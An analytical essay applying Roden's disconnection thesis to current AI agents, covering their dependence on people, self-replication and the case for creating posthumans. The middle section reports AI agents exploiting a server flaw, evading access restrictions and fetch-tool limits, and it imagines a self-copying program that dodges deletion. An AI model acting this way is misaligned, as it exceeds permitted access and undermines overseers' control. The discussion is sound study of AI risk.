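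That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. The argument shows that no test would detect every disconnection, but a test could still detect some. If a population of machines mined its own ore, repaired itself and built its successors for fifty years without human help, we could say that it had left the Wide Human, even if some stranger kind of agent had also left unnoticed. Dependence on people is easier to investigate than agency, because we can withdraw the people and see what stops working. Roden told Oraxiom in 2020 that the position he had built on functional autonomy "presupposes something like a stable, embodied agent". The definition remains usable for agents of that kind.

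Roden's doubt about the Wide Human itself is harder to answer. He fears that it may be "just another reification of 'us'", meaning that he may have treated a human point of view as a thing in the world. He argues for this only briefly in the 2018 article, but the doubt is supported by the fact that we have to start from biological humans to identify the system. An ant colony could also lose members to the outside, and we single out the web that contains *Homo sapiens* because we are in it.

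## Have AI agents begun to leave the Wide Human?

In 2012 Roden judged that artificial intelligence had not disconnected from the Wide Human. To disconnect, a part of the Wide Human would have to become "capable of going wild and following an independent career". The AI of the time could not do this because it depended on people to build and maintain it and on other human artefacts to power it.

Roden returned to the subject in 2013 in an article, *Posthuman Hyperplasticity: Smearing Omohundro's Basic AI Drives*. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argues that almost any advanced AI system with a goal would tend to protect itself, gather resources and keep its goal from changing, because doing so would help it reach the goal. If he is right, even machines designed for ordinary purposes would have a reason to seek independence. Roden's argument about hyperplastic agents counts against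 the last of these tendencies, since an agent that could not infer what it would want after altering itself could not ensure that it kept its goal. In any case, a tendency to seek independence would not show that any machine had achieved it.

The 2012 judgement predates today's AI agents, programs that use large language models to carry out long tasks by writing code and operating other software. We can check whether that judgement still holds by looking at who builds and maintains these agents, what powers them and how they replicate. The verdicts that follow are ours, not Roden's.

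### Building and maintenance

AI agents now do a good deal of the work of building AI. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how coding agents have sped up the company's research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better agents may account for only part of the increase.

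*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI estimated agents' success rates at 79% for monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and 25% for writing inference and serving code (the software that lets a finished model answer its users). An AI system cannot run without inference and serving code, so agents did badly at one of the jobs they would most need to do if people left.

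Success on single tasks is also a poor guide to how far agents could get alone. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks in a row, an agent has a 46% chance of completing each, and one failure ruins the project. The agent's chance of finishing is 0.46 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 2,400. With a 79% chance at each task, it is about 1 in 11. An agent could do much better by repeating failed tasks, but only if it could tell which ones had failed, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' judgement. People also chose the tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

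That may change. When the interviewees discussed ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them, but they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

Even if AI agents eventually did all the research, they would not have left the Wide Human. Roden's test requires independence from the whole system, not just from human researchers. The agents would still need factories to make chips and technicians to replace the ones that fail.

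Software maintenance raises a different question, because AI agents may be able to do it without people, who choose to stay involved. The Rundown AI describes a case from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to put the fix into use. It needed her permission but may not have needed her skill. A company can quickly drop a rule requiring permission, but Claude would still be unable to replace a burnt-out chip.

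To count as a wide human, something must also contribute to the system, and AI agents contribute more than they used to. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents. By Roden's definition, agents are becoming more firmly part of the Wide Human even as they need less help with each task.

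### Power and copying

AI models run in data centres, which draw electricity from power stations and grids that people operate. A data centre with its own solar panels would depend on people less. The panels' human origin would not matter, because Roden asks what a thing needs for its "continued functioning", not where it came from. A satellite whose owner has gone bankrupt may run on its solar panels for years without anybody's help. But it cannot replace a worn panel or build another satellite, so it will eventually stop and leave no successor. Roden's requirement of independent replication therefore excludes the satellite, and would exclude the data centre for the same reason.

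In 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a graduate student, copied itself onto thousands of computers across the early internet without their owners' permission. It stayed within the Wide Human because every copy needed a computer that people had made and kept running. An AI model that copied itself onto a stolen server would be in the same position. It might have escaped its developer's control, but to replicate outside the human network it would also have to reproduce the server. A test of whether a model can copy its own files therefore cannot show whether it could disconnect from the Wide Human.

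Breaking rules does not make an AI agent independent of humans either. Roden suggested in 2018 that posthumans would be able to acquire "purposes not set by humans", and an agent that breaks rules can look as if it has done so. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases of rule-breaking. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the cases involved American government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects.

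None of these actions made Claude less dependent on people, even where they broke rules. People made the websites, servers and shortening services, and maintained the computers Claude ran on. Working around a restriction also doesn't show that an agent has a purpose of its own, since it may be using a forbidden method to do what somebody asked.

So Roden's 2012 judgement still holds. People now do less of the building, but AI agents cannot yet maintain, power or reproduce the machines they run on.

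### A program that gives nothing back

Suppose a company uses an agent to sort invoices. After a faulty update, it stops sorting and copies itself from server to server, moving on whenever somebody deletes it. It uses electricity and storage but does nothing for anyone.

The program used to be a wide human, but a technical alteration ended its membership, because a wide human must contribute something and the program no longer does. It therefore seems to satisfy the first clause of the disconnection thesis, which would make it posthuman. But Roden also requires that a thing be able to function and replicate on its own, and the program cannot, since every copy would stop if people switched off the servers. By this standard it has not disconnected. The 2018 wording gives the same result, because the program still acts inside the Wide Human.

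Roden's rule that only agents can disconnect does not clearly remove the conflict, because this program, unlike a discarded phone, finds storage and avoids deletion. Functional autonomy comes in degrees, and a program that keeps itself going this well has some of it. Functional autonomy also includes becoming useful to other things, and the program falls short there because it is useful to nothing except perhaps its own copies.

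The program doesn't count as contributing just because it gives security firms work. By that standard, anything harmful enough to need treatment would contribute, including head lice, which give work to lotion makers.

Independence is a better test of whether the program is posthuman. The program would then be a parasite, neither a wide human nor a posthuman. This fits Roden's talk of technology "going wild", since a rat that lives on a restaurant's scraps has not gone wild the way a wolf has. But it means that a wide descendant can stop belonging to the Wide Human without becoming independent of it, so the words "ceased to belong" in the first clause do not capture what Roden means by disconnection.

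The distinction also matters for judging danger. A much more capable program that ran on stolen servers and shut down hospitals would still be a parasite, even if it killed many people.

### The case for making posthumans

No AI system has disconnected, but Roden argues that people have an interest in bringing about posthumans. The argument began as a problem he raised for transhumanists in 2010. He pointed out that they judge technologies by values such as personal autonomy, which might not apply to radically nonhuman beings. Yet he thought it would be morally unacceptable for them to ignore the possibility of such beings.

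By 2012 Roden had extended the problem to everyone and called it "the posthuman impasse". People ought to assess what their technology may lead to, because they would have produced it, but they might be unable to assess posthumans who were different enough from them. Roden illustrates this with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for any conscious person to follow, and inhabited planets are pulverized for more "productive" uses. Stross can stipulate that this future is dreadful because he invented it, but people who met real posthumans could not settle the question that way. Roden holds that we cannot even assume that a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than a world of humans without posthumans.

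His solution relies on diachronic emergence, which he takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A result is diachronically emergent if a process produces it over time and nobody could have inferred it from the starting state without letting the process run. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, is a small example. No general method can determine from a starting pattern whether it will die out, so often one has to run it to find out.

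Roden thinks disconnection would be like this because many unrelated technologies might cause it, and nobody can be sure which of them would work until somebody builds one. He compares today's forecasters to people in the nineteenth century, who could not have predicted the effects of George Boole's and Gottlob Frege's work on formal languages, which computer programming later depended on. In the 2011 abstract, Roden allowed for one way to predict a disconnection, by simulating it, but he thought a simulation powerful enough to do this might itself bring about a singularity.

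With this premise, the argument runs as follows:

1. People have an interest in evaluating the posthumans that their technology might produce.
2. Nobody can know the morally important features of a disconnection before it happens.
3. People will therefore be better placed to evaluate posthumans once a disconnection has happened.
4. So people have an interest in bringing posthumans about, or in becoming posthuman.

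One reply appeals to the precautionary principle, which places the burden of proof on anyone whose activity might cause great public harm. Nobody can prove in advance that a disconnection would be safe, so the principle seems to forbid disconnection.

Roden answers that it depends on how strict the principle is. A version that forbade every technology with uncertain long-term effects would also forbid giving technologies up, since people depend on them and might suffer badly without them. A more reasonable version would require some evidence of possible harm before anyone restricted a technology. But if disconnection is diachronically emergent, this evidence will not exist until the technology is almost able to cause a disconnection. Even cautious people would therefore have to develop the technology nearly that far to see the danger. Roden concludes that trying to produce posthumans is compatible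 with reasonable precaution.

The 2011 version went further than the 2012 chapter, which claims only an interest that other interests could outweigh. In 2011, Roden argued that precaution is justified only when people know what the worst case is, and that they cannot know this about posthumans. He inferred "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration", and preferred becoming posthuman to watching others do it, because those who changed might be able to shape the result.

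### Harm and warning

The argument is weakest in the move from the third step to the fourth. Someone may have an interest in knowing what a poison does without having any interest in drinking it. Roden says the purpose of evaluating posthumans is to make a good outcome more likely and avoid a bad one. Knowledge serves that purpose only if people can still act on it. People could not simply switch off a population of machines that had disconnected and stopped needing them, so the harm might be irreversible.

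Roden could reply that people would learn about later disconnections from the first. Once people have seen what a process produces, they can predict the same result from the same causes. This would favour starting with something small, such as a harmless microbe released on a remote island. But Roden also says that the technologies capable of causing disconnections may have little in common, so people might learn almost nothing about AI from the microbe.

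The 2011 claim about worst cases is too demanding, because knowing of one outcome that is bad enough is sufficient reason to be careful, even if nobody knows the worst one. The extinction of all humans is bad enough, and the 2012 chapter allows that some posthuman futures could quickly lead to it. On Roden's own view, nobody could know beforehand that posthuman lives would be good enough to make such a future good overall, so he couldn't justify taking the risk by appealing to that possibility.

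This also conflicts with Roden's claim that disconnection can happen gradually, over a period much longer than a human life. People would have time to notice a slow disconnection, and they could watch how much the machines still depended on them instead of having to predict what posthumans would value. OpenAI's figures already roughly measure one part of this dependence. People could decide now to stop development when machines became able to power and repair themselves, whatever the machines' moral character turned out to be. Roden warns that disconnection may be about to begin by the time a working technology exists, but if the process was slow, people could still stop it then.

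Still, Roden says only that disconnection could be slow. The Rundown AI reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. If this pace continues, there may be little time between the first sign of independence and the last. A warning might also be hard to act on, since a team that had replaced 40% of its members with agents could not easily give up the agents.

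In 2018 Roden added a political obstacle. A decision to create posthumans might change who "we" are, so nobody could settle beforehand who should have a say in it. This is a real difficulty for people deciding whether to alter themselves, but less of one for people deciding whether to build independent machines. People alive now can make that second decision, as they make others that affect later generations.

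In his review on Utopia or Dystopia, Rick Searle complains that Roden offers no guidance on existential risk, the danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose its prospects. This is a fair criticism of the 2012 argument, which gives people a reason to approach disconnection but no way to tell when they are too close. They also can't judge how dangerous something is by whether it is posthuman. The parasitic program could kill many people without being posthuman, while posthuman machines mining a distant asteroid might harm nobody.

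The dependence test still offers some guidance. People can stop a machine that depends on them for power and repairs by withholding both, at least if they can bear to lose what it does for them. They lose that means of control once the machine no longer needs them, which is a reason to delay disconnection until they know more about what would follow. Roden's premise that they cannot know much in advance strengthens that reason.
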